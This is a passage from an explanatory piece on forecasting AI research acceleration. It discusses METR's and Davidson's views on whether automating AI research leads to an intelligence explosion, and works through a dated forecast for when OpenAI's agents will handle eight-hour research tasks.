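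The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seemed to be driving it. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the current acceleration, but its reasons are redacted. A forecaster who trusts METR's judgement can use the 80% figure, while one who relies only on public evidence should allow for a much lower share.

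### Shorter timelines or an intelligence explosion

Even if METR's estimates are right, they do not settle what happens once AI can do all AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had thought and is improving faster. He sees it as only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress after automation keeps accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence.

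An explosion requires a feedback loop that grows stronger even if computing power stays fixed. In Davidson's three-stage loop, more capable AI provides more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Progress can accelerate only if each pass around the loop produces an improvement at least as large as the one that started it.

The assessment provides the most evidence about the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large increase in labour. The second stage depends on whether researchers run out of computing power for experiments. If labour could not replace computing power at all, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied, extra labour should have made little difference. If AI caused the twofold acceleration, that is evidence against this view. But it does not show that labour could speed up research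 tenfold without more computing power, and Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible.

Davidson changes his view only slightly for the third stage. Some of the recent progress came from new training methods that made improvements easier to find. A forecaster who attributes less of the acceleration to AI labour has to attribute more of it to unusually productive research effort, and that productivity may not last.

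Davidson thinks the loop may or may not lead to an explosion, and he is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. Forecasters should therefore give separate probabilities for the date of full automation and for what follows it.

### Making a forecast

Forecasters should first decide what quantity they are predicting. "When will AI replace programmers?" mixes ability, cost and employers' decisions, and no measure covers all three. They can, however, use existing data to predict when OpenAI's agents will complete, without help, half of the research tasks that would take a person eight hours.

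The closest measure is then OpenAI's success rate on such tasks, not METR's benchmark. OpenAI's October figures imply that its agents succeed half the time on tasks of 2.2 hours, so eight hours is about 1.9 doublings away. That would take about 7 months if the agents improve as fast as the benchmark horizon, 9 months if the task length doubles every five months, as in OpenAI's figures, and 13 months at half the benchmark's rate. The forecast is that the agents will reach eight hours between May and November 2027.

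This forecast needs no further discount for missing context, because the tasks come from OpenAI's own work. A forecaster who starts from METR's 27 hours should apply only one discount, because the discount for context already includes some quality failures. Dividing by 10 for missing context and again by 6 for the difference between automatic grading and maintainers' decisions would reduce the horizon to 27 minutes, far below the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data. Dividing by 60 instead of the roughly 12 that would match OpenAI's data adds more than eight months to the forecast.

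The best measure depends on what is being forecast. For the number of hours developers will save, the best starting point is a recent trial of people doing similar work, adjusted for newer models and for the selection effects METR described. A time horizon would leave out the time developers spend prompting the model and checking its output. For the speed of AI research, capability trends at AI companies are more direct evidence than either trials or time horizons, although the cause of any acceleration remains uncertain.

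Finally, the forecaster should write down which result would change the estimate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026. In October 2027, that rate should be about 71% if the agents keep up with the benchmark, and about 54% if they improve at half its rate. Both predictions assume that the mix of tasks stays the same and that success keeps falling with task length as it did in October 2026. In April 2027 the predictions would be 54% and 44%, and a modest change in the tasks could produce that 10-point difference. A low rate in April would therefore be a weak reason to change the forecast, but a rate near 54% in October 2027 would be a good reason to expect the gap to keep widening.
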